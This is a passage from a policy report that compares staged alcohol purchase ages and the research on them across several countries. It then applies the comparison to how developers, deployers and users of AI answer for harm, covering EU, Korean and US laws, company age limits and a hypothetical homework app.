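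The contrast between Sweden and the United States is reasonable to notice, but it cannot show that separate ages for bars and shops caused the difference. Americans at 21 have had three more years than Swedes at 18 to grow up and to practise drinking illegally. Most Americans have also been driving for years by 21. If Swedish road deaths are excluded because Swedes can get a driving licence at 18, while American road deaths stay in the total, Sweden is bound to look safer. The American survey also asked about the past 12 months, while the Swedish one asked about the past 30 days. Another American survey, which asked about the past month, found that drinking days rose by about 27% at 21.

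In the Australian state of New South Wales, people can both drink in bars and buy from shops at 18. Jason Lindo, Peter Siminski and Oleg Yerokhin found that reported drinking days nearly doubled there at that birthday, but road accidents did not rise much. In *Breaking the Link Between Legal Access to Alcohol and Motor Vehicle Accidents* (2016), they credit a campaign against drink-driving. So a country can avoid one of the worst American effects without splitting the age. In Canada, which also has a single age for bars and shops, Russell Callaghan and colleagues found in 2013 that alcohol-related hospital admissions rose by 17% at the legal age, less than the 26% rise in Sweden, which splits the age.

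Heckley and colleagues suggest that Swedish health care may prevent some deaths that would occur elsewhere. Sweden also has a shop monopoly with restricted hours. Any of these could account for part of the gap. To isolate the effect of having two ages, a researcher would want a country that switched between one age limit and two, with good records from before and after the change. Sweden last changed its ages in 1969. The death and hospital records begin that year, and the drinking survey began more than 30 years later.

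### Denmark's lower age for shops

Denmark, by contrast, was stricter with bars than with shops. Bars and restaurants could not serve alcohol to anyone under 18, while shops had no age limit until 1998. Before then, a 12-year-old could legally buy beer in a supermarket but not in a café.

The change followed a public argument in 1997 about alcopops (sweet drinks that mix alcohol and soda) and about a European survey in which Danish teenagers ranked among the heaviest drinkers. Parliament then raised the shop age in steps. *Short- and Long-Term Effects of Adolescent Alcohol Access* (Datta Gupta and Nilsson, 2018) measured how each step affected injuries. Throughout the study period, which ended in 2013, Danish teenagers could buy beer and wine in shops at a younger age than in bars.

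| Date | New rule for shops | Change in yearly injuries per 1,000 people newly barred from buying |
|---|---|---|
| July 1998 | No sales under 15 | About 20 fewer |
| July 2004 | No sales under 16 | About 10 fewer |
| March 2011 | No sales under 18 of drinks of 16.5% alcohol or more | About 12 fewer |

The method is called difference-in-differences. Datta Gupta and Nilsson took hospital records for everyone in Denmark aged 12 to 20 and compared how injuries changed among those who had just lost the right to buy with how they changed among other teenagers over the same years. If injuries were falling for everyone, the comparison group shows it, and only the extra fall counts as an effect of the law. In symbols:

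y = β × Prohibited + age effects + year effects + error

"Prohibited" is the share of the year in which a person could not lawfully buy alcohol in a shop, and β is the effect of the ban. The researchers also let each age group have its own trend, then checked the result using only a few years around each reform.

The 1998 reform reduced injuries by roughly 6%, a result that held in every version of the analysis. The later reforms cut injuries by perhaps 3% or 4%, although the 2004 estimate became uncertain in the narrowest comparison. Danes cannot drive until 18, so young drunk drivers probably account for little of these effects, which avoids the problem that spoils the Swedish figures on deaths. The study found no clear effects on alcohol poisoning or deaths, but both are rare at these ages.

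Datta Gupta and Nilsson also followed people into their twenties. In their preferred estimates, people whom the 1998 law had stopped from buying alcohol at ages 12 to 14 had about 20% fewer injuries between ages 15 and 28. That estimate deserves some caution because the simplest version of the calculation shows almost no effect, and it would be strange for a ban to prevent proportionally more injuries years later than while it applied. The 2004 reform had no detectable long-term effect, and neither reform clearly changed how many people finished school or university.

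In surveys before the 2004 reform, more than 40% of 15-year-olds said they had bought alcohol in a shop in the past month. An evaluation by Jørgensen and colleagues (2006) found that this share fell by almost half after the reform. Drinking among 15-year-olds fell by only about 7% compared with other age groups, probably because parents and friends kept supplying them. The 1998 reform affected younger children, whose drinking Danish families considered less normal. Monthly drinking among pupils of about 12 to 14 fell by 36% between 1997 and 2001, compared with 17% among older pupils.

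The Danish experience is therefore good evidence that raising the shop age does some good even when many shops and parents ignore its purpose. This supports the part of the Swedish rule that restricts shops. It does not show that bars are a safer place to start drinking, because Denmark kept its bar age at 18 throughout and nobody could observe the effect of an earlier start in bars. The Danes affected were also much younger than the 18- and 19-year-olds whom Systembolaget turns away.

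There is also weak evidence of the peer effect that Swedish legislators had in mind. Alcohol poisoning and intoxication declined among 14-year-olds after the 2004 reform stopped 15-year-olds from buying alcohol, even though the rules for 14-year-olds had not changed. Datta Gupta and Nilsson mention that friends may be the reason, but they did not test this, and the pattern comes from a graph of rare events.

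### New Zealand's choice between three ages

New Zealand nearly copied the Swedish arrangement. It had lowered its purchase age from 20 to 18 in 1999, and many doctors and police officers later blamed the change for more teenage drunkenness. In its 2009–2010 review of the liquor laws, the Law Commission first proposed keeping 18 for bars and restaurants and returning to 20 for shops, as Scoop's *Alcohol purchase age debate* (2012) recounts. It then recommended 20 for both. The government preferred the split age and put it in its Alcohol Reform Bill, which passed its first reading in November 2010 by 114 votes to three, according to RNZ's *Vote on liquor purchasing age not until next year* (2010).

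Judith Collins, who took over the bill as justice minister, said that it would target binge drinking without punishing responsible drinkers (quoted in *Sign of the coming apocalypse*, in the student magazine *Critic*). People who gave evidence to the Justice and Electoral Committee's *Alcohol Reform Bill* (2011) inquiry made almost the same argument as the Swedes. They said that young people were "preloading", which means drinking heavily at home or at a party and arriving at the bar already drunk. They argued that if shops refused to sell to 18- and 19-year-olds, people of that age would have to do more of their drinking under supervision and would find it harder to buy alcohol for younger friends and relatives.

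Some publicans agreed. Reg Hennessy, a Rotorua publican and vice-president of the Hospitality Association, said in *Publican slams drink vote* (Bateson, 2012) that the split would have stopped people filling up on cheap alcohol from supermarkets and wholesalers. He had a commercial interest in the rule, which would have sent two years' worth of young customers to places like his, but he could still be right about preloading.

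The trade was divided, however. In the Otago Daily Times' *Dismay over alcohol vote*, David Kenny, who ran a licensing trust in the rural district of Clutha, said that a split age would have been hard to control in country hotels. The Justice and Electoral Committee had heard the same complaint. Many of these hotels have a bar and a bottle shop in one building, so staff would have had to apply a different age at each counter. Sweden has the same split ages that New Zealand was considering, but it hardly has this problem because its state monopoly, which New Zealand lacks, keeps bars and bottle shops apart.

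Kevin Hague, a Green MP, objected that there was no evidence for a split age. He was right at the time. Sweden had used one for 95 years, but the Lund study was still six years away. The harm from the 1999 change was also open to dispute. Datta Gupta and Nilsson cite one team that found more road injuries among teenagers after the change. They also cite Stefan Boes and Steven Stillman, who found more alcohol-related hospital admissions but no rise in crashes or average drinking after allowing for other changes over time.

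Hague also thought that bars were a poor place to learn to drink, because new drinkers would find their role models in what he called "the dysfunctional drinking culture of the rest of us". His argument challenges a central assumption of the case for a lower bar age, that young drinkers find better company in a bar than at a private party. The Swedish figures on assaults give his doubt some support.

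Denis O'Rourke of the New Zealand First party called the split illogical and "just a cop-out", according to ParliamentToday.co.nz's *Alcohol Purchase Age Kept At 18*. He did not believe that young people behaved better in bars than after buying from a bottle shop. The rule had a logic, though, since a bar can stop serving someone who is drinking too much, while a shop has no control over drinking after the sale. Nobody had the evidence to show whether that made enough difference.

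Others thought it absurd to let people vote, marry and join the army at 18 but not buy a bottle of wine. The youth wing of the ACT party complained, in NBR's *Drinking stays at 18* (2012), that a 19-year-old soldier would lose the freedom to drink a glass of wine at home. This was an exaggeration, because the proposal would only have stopped the soldier from buying the wine in a shop. An 18-year-old from Dunedin told the Otago Daily Times that people his age would just "find someone who's 20 to get it for you". Heckley and colleagues later gave the same explanation for why so little changed when Swedes turned 20.

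Parliament held a conscience vote on 30 August 2012, so the parties left their members free to choose. If none of the three options won a majority, the least popular would drop out and members would vote again. In the first round, 50 members chose 18 for both bars and shops, 38 chose 20 for both, and 33 chose the split. The split, which was the government's proposal, was therefore eliminated. The Otago Daily Times' *Key 'disappointed' by drinking age vote* reported that the prime minister, John Key, and the Labour leader, David Shearer, had both voted for it.

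The run-off kept the age at 18 by 68 votes to 53. Some accounts give 69 to 53, including Collins's statement that day, *Alcohol purchase age to stay at 18* (2012). RNZ's *No change to alcohol purchasing age* (2012) attributes the extra vote to a counting mistake, which Parliament was to correct at its next sitting on 11 September. The lower figure is also consistent with the first round, since both rounds then total 121 votes.

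Collins said afterwards that Parliament had given up an effective way to curb problem drinking, according to NZ Newswire's *New Zealand* (2012). Jennie Connor, a professor of preventive medicine at the University of Otago, blamed the voting procedure. She argued that most members wanted to raise the age, but that offering them two ways to do it had divided their votes. She was partly right, since 71 of the 121 members began by supporting a higher age for shops. But Kiwiblog's *The alcohol purchase age breakdowns* shows that once the split-age option was gone, 18 of its 33 supporters moved to an age of 18 and only 15 moved to 20, which left 20 without a majority.

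A majority of members may have preferred the split age to 18, but Parliament never voted directly between the two. The split would have won by a single vote if 28 of the 38 members who preferred 20 had accepted it as their second choice. O'Rourke would presumably have refused, and nobody recorded what the other 37 would have done.

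## Higher ages for stronger drinks

New Zealand's members of parliament argued over where an 18-year-old should be able to buy alcohol, while in Germany the minimum purchase age depends on the kind of alcohol. People there may buy beer, wine and sparkling wine from 16, in both shops and pubs, but must wait until 18 for spirits.

German law sets the higher age by type of drink and does not mention a percentage. *Abschied vom Branntwein*, a notice from Bavaria's youth office (Bayerisches Landesjugendamt), gives the wording in force since 2018. Under this wording, 16-year-olds may buy beer, wine, wine-like drinks and mixtures of these with soft drinks, while every other alcoholic drink is reserved for adults. So a 16-year-old may buy a wine of 13% but not a can of vodka and lemonade at 5%. The Austrian state of Tyrol has a similar rule, which also excludes mixed drinks that contain spirits,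 according to Jusline's *§ 18 T-JFJSG Alkoholische Getränke und Zubereitungen* (2024). A shop assistant can apply such a rule by reading the label, but the type of drink is only a rough guide to its strength.

Finland sets its age limits by alcohol percentage, and has different rules for bars and shops. *Coming of Age* (Böckerman, Haapanen and Jepsen, 2025) reports that an 18-year-old may drink anything in a bar, including spirits, and may buy drinks of up to 22% alcohol to take home. Only people aged 20 or over may buy stronger drinks to take home. Finnish 18-year-olds can therefore buy much stronger drinks in shops than Swedish 18-year-olds, who can buy nothing above 3.5%.

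### Room for error

The usual argument for a higher age is that it is easier to drink too much of a stronger drink by mistake. Half a litre of beer at 5% contains 25 ml of pure alcohol, while half a litre of vodka at 40% contains 200 ml. A person would have to drink four litres of the beer to get that much, which takes time. Alcohol also takes a while to act, so someone drinking vodka from the bottle can swallow a dangerous amount before feeling very drunk. This may be why Finland restricts spirits sold by the bottle more than spirits sold by the glass, since bar staff measure out spirits and can stop serving.

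The objection is that a teenager who wants to get drunk can drink more beer instead, since a small bottle contains about as much alcohol as a 4 cl shot of vodka. A percentage limit also leaves some fairly strong drinks available at the lower age. In Finland, an 18-year-old can buy a half-litre bottle of 21% liqueur, which contains more than half as much alcohol as a vodka bottle of the same size.

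A German survey gives the objection some support. *The Effects of Stepwise Minimum Legal Drinking Age Legislation on Mortality* (Kamalow and Siedler, 2019) reports on a survey of about 17,000 people aged 14 to 19 in three eastern states. The share who had binged in the past four weeks rose by 5 to 9 percentage points at 16, when beer and wine became legal. At 18, the share who had drunk spirits in the past week rose by 5 or 6 points, but binge drinking did not rise. Legal access to spirits seems mostly to have changed what people drank, whereas legal access to beer and wine changed how heavily they seem to have drunk.

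The higher age for spirits may still be useful. By 18, those inclined to binge had already had two years of legal beer, and the survey cannot show what they would have done with legal vodka at 16. The limit had some practical effect, because respondents found beer and wine easier to get at 16 but spirits only at 18. The share who got their alcohol from friends fell by about 18 percentage points at 16, which suggests that older friends had been supplying many of those under 16.

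### Deaths at 16 and 18 in Germany

Kamalow and Siedler then asked whether more young people die once they can buy alcohol. They used a regression discontinuity at each birthday, with records of all of the roughly 44,000 deaths among residents aged 14 to 19 from 1992 to 2015. They also analysed police reports on fatal road accidents from 2002 to 2015. The ranges below come from fitting first straight lines and then curves to the data on each side of the birthday.

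| Deaths | At 16 | At 18 |
|---|---|---|
| All causes | Up 11–15% | Up 34–36% |
| Motor accidents, mainly drivers | Up 61–91% | Up 119–124% |
| Other external causes | No clear change | No clear change |
| Drivers recorded as sober | Up 150–192% | Up 219–221% |
| Drivers recorded as having drunk | No clear change | No clear change |

Road deaths account for almost all of the large rise in deaths. Germans can get a licence for light motorcycles at 16 and for cars at 18, the same ages at which they can first buy new types of alcohol. Suicides, homicides and deaths directly linked to alcohol showed no clear jump at either age.

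The police reports help separate the effect of drinking from that of driving. A new right to buy spirits cannot explain the death of a sober 18-year-old driver, so a jump in sober deaths measures the danger of being a new driver. Deaths of drivers who had been drinking could rise for either reason, but there was little evidence that they did. At 16 the estimated increase was only four to six deaths over the whole period. At 18 the straight-line version showed a rise of about 52% and the curved version a fall of about 26%, neither distinguishable from zero. Kamalow and Siedler conclude that new drivers explain most of the extra deaths and that alcohol played a minor part at most.

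This is better evidence than the Swedish study provides, because that study could not distinguish drunk drivers from sober ones. But the exact size of the alcohol effect is less certain, because so few drunk drivers died at these ages that the straight-line estimate cannot rule out a doubling at 18. The straight-line estimate also showed a rise of about 14% at 16 in boys' deaths from external causes other than motor accidents, though the curved estimate left this uncertain.

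Germany's road laws may also have helped. Since August 2007, Germany has banned drivers under 21 from having any alcohol in their blood. From 2008 onwards, the estimated jump in deaths of drunk drivers was almost exactly zero at 16 and slightly negative at 18. A country that copied Germany's drinking ages but not its driving laws might see more deaths.

### Finland at 18 and 20

Böckerman and colleagues used national registers covering around three million Finns born from 1955 to 1998. They compared deaths and hospital stays in the 12 months before and after each birthday, separately for men and women. "Uncertain" in the table marks estimates that pass only a loose statistical test.

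| Outcome | Men at 18 | Women at 18 | Men at 20 | Women at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All deaths | Up 27% | Up 20%, uncertain | No clear change | No clear change |
| Accidental deaths | Up 61% | No clear change | Up 19% | No clear change |
| Deaths to which alcohol contributed | Up 35% | Up 112%, uncertain | Up 40% | No clear change |
| Suicides | Up 20% | Up 118% | No clear change | Up 46%, uncertain |
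| Hospital stays after traffic accidents | Up 37% | Up 59% | Up 21% | Down 13% |
| Hospital stays after suicide attempts | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | Up 19% |
| Alcohol-related hospital stays | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

Some of the largest percentage increases describe very rare events. Suicides among women more than doubled at 18, but the rise was from about 0.3 to 0.7 a month per 100,000 women. Among men, deaths from all causes rose by about 1.6 a month per 100,000, from a starting level of 6. That increase was half as large when the researchers looked at six months on each side of age 18 instead of 12.

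The last row is surprising because IZA World of Labor's *Coming of age*, a short summary by the same three economists, says that alcohol-related admissions rise at the legal age, but their main results show no clear rise for either sex at 18 or 20. The evidence that alcohol did harm comes mainly from the deaths.

Finns can also get a car licence at 18, so, as in Germany, the effects of driving and drinking are hard to separate. Böckerman and colleagues had licence dates only for people still alive in 2017, so they could account for licences when studying hospital stays but not deaths. Doing so reduced the jump in traffic injuries by roughly a quarter, and they infer that legal access to alcohol explains most of the rest.

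Another of their comparisons makes that doubtful. Traffic injuries did not jump at 18 among people who never got a licence, while the jump was about three times the average among those who got one within two weeks of their 18th birthday. People without licences may differ in other ways, but this looks more like an effect of driving than of drinking. Alcohol-related hospital stays did rise at 18 among men without a licence, though, so the new right to drink probably did some harm of its own.

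Finland's age of 20 is more useful for judging a limit on strong drink, because people can already get a car licence at 18. At 20, men's deaths involving alcohol still rose by about 40%, or 0.9 a month per 100,000, and their traffic injuries rose too. This is some evidence that the spirits limit had been reducing harm, even though 18- and 19-year-olds could already drink vodka in bars. The results for women are harder to interpret, because their suicides may have risen at 20, whereas Heckley and colleagues found that suicides fell at that age in Sweden.

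### Effects on younger brothers and sisters

When Finns turn 18, they can buy beer, but the law doesn't change for their younger siblings. Böckerman and colleagues linked each person to siblings up to eight years younger who shared at least one parent, then looked for a sudden change in the younger sibling's health when the older one turned 18. The younger siblings vary in age at that point, so a sudden change is unlikely to come from their own growing up.

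The clearest effects were on boys. When the older sibling turned 18, younger brothers' hospital stays after suicide attempts nearly doubled, from about 5 to 11 a month per million, and their stays after traffic accidents rose by 12%. Deaths to which alcohol contributed were rare but rose more than tenfold, from about 0.3 to a little over 3 a month per million. Among younger sisters, alcohol-related hospital stays rose by 21%.

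When the older sibling turned 20 and could buy spirits, younger brothers' deaths from all causes rose by 27% and their accidental deaths by 23%. Younger sisters' deaths showed no clear change. Some younger brothers would have turned 18 at about this time, but adjusting for that changed the results little.

IZA World of Labor offers three possible reasons: an older sibling can make alcohol easier to get, make drinking seem more normal, and change how the family behaves. Finnish law forbids adults to give alcohol to anyone under 18, so an older sibling who legally buys beer commits an offence by giving it to a younger brother under that age.

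The increase in traffic injuries probably has a different cause. It shrank by more than half, and was no longer distinguishable from zero, once the researchers controlled for the older sibling's driving licence. There was almost no increase where the older sibling had no licence. The younger brothers may have been passengers in a new driver's car. If so, one person's permission to drive still affected someone else.

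The evidence on alcohol is weaker than the percentages suggest. The rise in younger brothers' alcohol deaths appears when the researchers use 9 or 12 months on each side of the birthday, but not clearly with 6, 15 or 18. The rise in their deaths at the older sibling's twentieth birthday came mostly from families with earlier birth years, and was close to zero among people born from 1975 onwards. The result for sisters' hospital stays is more consistent, though it also weakens in the widest comparisons. Of the forty sibling estimates in the main results, six are statistically significant by the usual test, when chance alone would produce about two. All six are increases in harm, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the whole pattern.

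It is also unclear whether siblings passed the alcohol to each other at home. The registers show whether siblings lived in the same municipality, but not whether they shared a house. Several of the effects on brothers were larger where the siblings lived in different municipalities. That group was small, so its estimates are rough, but the pattern fits poorly with a younger brother taking beer from the family fridge. He might instead copy an older brother who has moved away, or drink during visits.

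Even with these doubts, the sibling results matter for where a government sets the lowest purchase age. They suggest that Sweden's legislators had reason to worry about 18-year-olds buying alcohol for younger friends. A study that counts only harm to the new buyers will probably understate the total harm from lowering the age.

### What a birthday can measure

The German and Finnish studies both measure what happens when a new permission begins. To judge whether introducing alcohol in steps is better, researchers would also need to know what happens without the steps. A German who first buys vodka at 18 has already been allowed to buy beer for two years, and nobody can observe how the same person would have behaved if both had become legal at 16, or both at 18.

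Kamalow and Siedler contrast their results with the extra deaths found in countries that have a single age. But Germany also differs from those countries in its driving laws and drinking habits, so the stepped ages may not be the reason alcohol deaths stayed low. Young Germans also gain freedoms besides driving at these ages. They may stay in pubs without a parent until midnight from 16 and as late as they like from 18, and either change could lead to more drinking whatever the rule on spirits.

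A birthday study also misses harm that builds up slowly. Luukkonen, Tarkiainen and colleagues avoided this problem in *Minimum legal drinking age and alcohol-attributable morbidity and mortality by age 63* (2023). They compared Finns born from 1944 to 1954, who could start buying alcohol at different ages because of a 1969 reform. Those who had to wait until 20 or 21 had less alcohol-related illness and fewer alcohol-related deaths later in life than those who could buy at 18. This suggests that a later start can prevent some harm rather than just delay it. However, the study compared people by when they could start buying alcohol, so it does not show whether spirits need a higher age limit than beer.

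The closest thing to a direct test is Denmark's 2011 ban on shop sales of stronger drinks to 16- and 17-year-olds, who could still buy beer and wine. Some presumably drank more beer instead, but Datta Gupta and Nilsson found that injuries in this age group still fell.

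## What developers, deployers and end users each answer for

Denmark's 2011 ban on stronger drinks made shops responsible. To write a similar rule for AI, lawmakers must first decide which company counts as the seller. A model's developer may never deal with its users, and the company that does may know little about how the model works.

### Two meanings of "deployer"

The EU's AI Act divides most duties between a "provider" and a "deployer". The European Commission's *Article 3*, an official online copy of the definitions, defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. It defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in "a personal non-professional activity". Many other writers use "deployer" for a company that builds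 a product on a model.

In the earlier example of the contract-checking tool, the software firm is a provider under EU law because it markets the tool under its own name. The law office that uses the tool is a deployer. The law firm Freshfields notes that deployers must monitor how high-risk systems operate. A lawyer from the office who asks a chatbot at home to plan a holiday is neither a provider nor a deployer, so she has none of the duties the Act gives to either role. Other laws still apply at home, so a person who uses a chatbot to write fraudulent emails can still commit fraud.

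*Recital 13* of the Act's preamble, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, also notes that using a system may affect people other than the deployer. If an employer uses software to rank CVs, for example, it affects applicants who never touch the system. A rule that considers only sellers and users would leave them out.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The roles it defines are closer to ordinary usage. In the law firm Shin & Kim's translation, an "AI developer" develops and provides AI, and an "AI deployer" offers products or services that use a developer's AI. One company can hold both roles, and a company that only tests AI internally is not a deployer, according to ZwillGen's *A Window Into South Korea’s AI Basic Act*. Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) warns that the Korean roles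 do not match the EU's.

| Party | EU AI Act | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Company that trains the model | Provider | AI developer |
| Firm that sells the contract tool | Provider | AI deployer |
| Law office that uses the tool | Deployer | User |
| Private person at home | Neither | User |

A Korean deployer has to tell people that its product relies on generative AI and to label what the AI produces. Under the final guidelines, this duty applies only to deployers, not to users, according to Chambers' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry*. A film student who makes a clip with an AI video app therefore has no labelling duty under the Act, but the company behind the app does. The guidelines also allow more flexible labels for output that stays inside the service than for output that people download or share, much as alcohol rules distinguish between on-premises and off-premises sale.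 The maximum fine is only 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

Texas distinguishes developers from deployers but places the same main prohibitions on both. Neither may intentionally aim an AI system at encouraging suicide, violence or crime. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection*, in force since January 2026, defines a developer as someone whose system is "offered, sold, leased, given, or otherwise provided" in the state, so the law also covers companies that give their systems away.

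Companies can also divide responsibility by contract, but Colorado is about to limit how far they can do so. It repealed its 2024 AI law before it took effect, as Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) reports, and the replacement is due to start on 1 January 2027. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, developers and deployers will be liable for unlawful discrimination based on their relative fault. Any contract clause that shields a company from liability for its own discrimination will be void. For example, the developer of a biased tenant-screening tool could not make landlords pay for the developer's share of the harm.

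### The deployer as a licensed bar

A bar buys beer from a brewery and must refuse to serve it to a 15-year-old. A deployer is likewise both customer and gatekeeper, because it buys access to a model from a developer and decides who may use the resulting product and for what.

Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) argue in *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for American lawmakers, that responsibility should fall on whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply. A deployer controls the design of its product and the setting in which people encounter the model, so they would hold it responsible for design flaws and foreseeable failures. They would shift liability to a user who misuses the product in a sophisticated way that the deployer could not reasonably have expected. Their reasoning supports comparing deployers to bars, though they do not make that comparison themselves.

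The comparison is weaker on licensing. A bar needs a licence from a public authority, which has no commercial interest in selling more beer. Most deployers need no licence, but they need a contract with a developer. The developer can set conditions, look for abuse and close the account. Losing that account could ruin a small company, much as losing a licence could ruin a bar. But the developer usually earns money from each request, so it has less reason than a licensing authority to be strict.

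A developer that hosts a model can often read the requests people send to it, while a brewery has no idea who drinks its beer. The developer may not know who those people are or how old they are, but the deployer may know both. OpenAI asks its business customers to attach a scrambled identifier for each user, so that it can act against one abusive user without learning their name or cutting off the product's other users.

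Like a brewery with its own bar, a developer that runs its own chatbot cannot rely on anyone else to check who is allowed access.

### Age limits in the companies' own terms

Developers do not always set the same age limits for their own chatbots and for their customers' products. In late 2025, Anthropic's consumer terms required users of its Claude app to be at least 18. But its business customers could build products for younger people if they disclosed that the product used AI, followed children's privacy law and added safeguards such as age checks, content filters and monitoring. Anthropic could audit these customers and cut off their access.

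Google did roughly the opposite. Teenagers in most countries could use its Gemini app from 13, and younger children could use it through a parent-supervised account. But businesses using Gemini models through Google's developer API could not put them in apps that were aimed at under-18s or likely to be used by them.

OpenAI allowed people to use ChatGPT at 13, but they needed a parent's permission if they were under 18. Its terms for businesses did not ban products for teenagers, but they prohibited customers from sending OpenAI personal data about children under 13, or under a higher age where local law set one.

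Anthropic's arrangement resembles Sweden's, since it admits younger people only where another business has agreed to look after them. There are reasonable arguments for both this arrangement and Google's. A company that sells software to schools may know its users' ages from the class register, which Anthropic cannot see. Google can build parental controls into its own app but cannot easily check thousands of other developers' apps.

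A 15-year-old who lies about their age to open an account breaks a contract but does not normally commit an offence. The company could do little to enforce the contract in court, because American law generally lets minors cancel their contracts. The terms may be more useful to the company as a defence. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They claimed that ChatGPT's conversational warmth had encouraged him, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025). In its response to the court, OpenAI argued, among other things, that he had broken its terms, which required a parent's consent. An English shop could not defend selling alcohol to someone underage just by pointing to an age limit on a sign.

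### Age limits in law

American lawmakers have begun to replace these private terms with public rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026. Many concern companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support.

California's SB 243, passed in 2025 and in force since January 2026, puts its duties on the "operator", meaning whoever makes a companion chatbot available to people in the state, and creates no offence for minors who use one. Every operator must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell them that they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexual images or urging the minor to engage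 in sexual conduct. Anyone injured by a violation can sue the operator for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

A serious weakness of SB 243 is that it does not require anyone to check ages. The extra duties begin only when the operator knows that the user is a minor, so an operator that never asks may have fewer duties than one that does. English alcohol law encourages checks, because a shop that fails to ask for proof of age loses its defence. Another California law, AB 1043, should narrow this gap from January 2027. As passed in 2025, it requires operating systems to ask for a user's age during device setup and pass an age range to apps. An app company that receives the age range is then treated as knowing it, although the age entered during setup may be false.

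The proposed federal GUARD Act, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), is much stricter. Any company that offers an AI companion to the public would have to verify that each user is an adult, and a typed birth date would not be enough. On the day the law took effect, the company would have to freeze every existing companion account until its owner passed an age check. It would also have to block anyone it found to be a minor and repeat the checks periodically.

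A company that broke these rules could face a civil penalty of up to $250,000 per violation. The bill also creates criminal fines of up to $250,000 for knowingly or recklessly offering a chatbot that engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or pushes them towards suicide or violence. It contains no penalty for a minor who gets past the check.

The Senate Judiciary Committee changed who would answer for these crimes. The original bill would have made it an offence to "design, develop, or make available" such a chatbot, which could have reached the developer of the underlying model. The revised bill covers only those who make the chatbot publicly available. If a small company builds a companion on a larger company's model, the small company would be the main target. The committee had good reason to focus on the company that deals directly with the child, but the developer may be better able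 to train the harmful behaviour out of the model.

The committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to Senator Hawley's office in *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). It sent the bill to the full Senate on 11 May, but the bill is not yet law and competes with other proposals. In August a Senate committee advanced four other child-safety proposals, which conflict with a package the House has already passed, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

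New York's legislature chose a similar target in June 2026, when it passed a bill that bars companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026).

Both bills follow the French approach to alcohol, which penalises the seller but not the young buyer. *AI Apps Need a Higher Minimum Age*, an essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, defends this choice. It accepts that children can get round an age limit, but argues that the limit is meant for companies, which could no longer court children as customers while claiming that parental controls make this safe.

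OpenAI voluntarily began introducing age estimation in ChatGPT in January 2026, after announcing the plan in September 2025. The system uses signals such as how long an account has existed, when the person is active, how they use the chatbot and what age they gave. If the estimate is under 18 or inconclusive, ChatGPT applies tighter limits on material such as sexual role-play and depictions of self-harm. Adults the system misjudges can prove their age with a selfie through an outside company.

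Here OpenAI does the checking, and the system itself creates no legal penalty for anyone. A teenager it identifies commits no offence and can keep using a restricted version. An adult it mistakes for a teenager bears the inconvenience. In Kraakman's terms, OpenAI acts as a chaperone, because it can revise its judgement as the person keeps using the service. The system also makes it easier to relax the rules for adults. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out that within a month of announcing the plan, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said verified adults would be able to create erotica.

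### A homework app

Suppose a small company in California builds a homework app for pupils aged 11 to 16. The app sends each question to a large developer's general model and shows the pupil an explanation. Some families buy the app, and some schools buy it for a whole class.

| Party | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Developer | Apply its own terms to the app company; if it is a large developer, publish a safety framework and report serious incidents |
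| App company | Choose a model whose terms allow products for minors; add the safeguards that those terms require; obtain a parent's consent before collecting personal data from children under 13 |
| School | Protect pupils' records; decide how much help counts as cheating |
| Parent | Give or refuse consent for a child under 13 |
| Pupil | Follow the app's terms and the school's rules; obey the general law |

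The app company has the most duties, and the first, complying with the model developer's terms, could determine whether it can offer the product at all. Under the terms of late 2025, it could not have used Google's developer API, but it could have used Anthropic's models if it added the required safeguards. The developer's public duties come from California's SB 53. Curl and Rozenshtein note that the state can seek up to $1,000,000 from a developer that fails to report safety incidents or follow its own framework.

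Small design choices could add further duties. A tutor that only explains algebra is probably not a companion chatbot under SB 243. If the company turned it into a cartoon owl that remembers each pupil, asks about their day and says it missed them, it could count as one, and the break reminders and suicide procedure would then apply. It might also count as a companion under the GUARD Act, and the company would then have to shut out every minor, which means all of its pupils.

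The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill barring children from AI chatbots* reports that critics of the GUARD Act had warned it could stop children from using chatbots for homework. The revised text eases this problem by requiring age checks only for companions, not for every chatbot it covered originally. It still seems reasonable to fear that heavy fines will make companies exclude minors from harmless tools, since the line between a friendly tutor and a companion is unclear.

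Marking pupils' work would also change the app's legal position abroad. South Korea's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* lists student assessment as a high-impact use, according to CSET's translation. The EU treats software that evaluates learning outcomes as high-risk, though a 2026 amendment postponed most of the high-risk duties until December 2027. Once those duties apply, a school that uses the app to mark essays will have to monitor it as a deployer under EU law, while the pupil will still be neither a provider nor a deployer.

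Pupils can break the law with the app, but the offence usually lies in what they do with it. Nearly all American states ban fake intimate images of real people, so a 16-year-old who makes one of a classmate may commit an offence whatever tool they use. Other cases depend on what the company should have expected. If a 13-year-old says that a question about making drugs is for a chemistry essay, a company that sells homework help to 13-year-olds should have expected that. By Curl and Rozenshtein's test, the company should answer for such a failure.

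### Showing a card and uploading one

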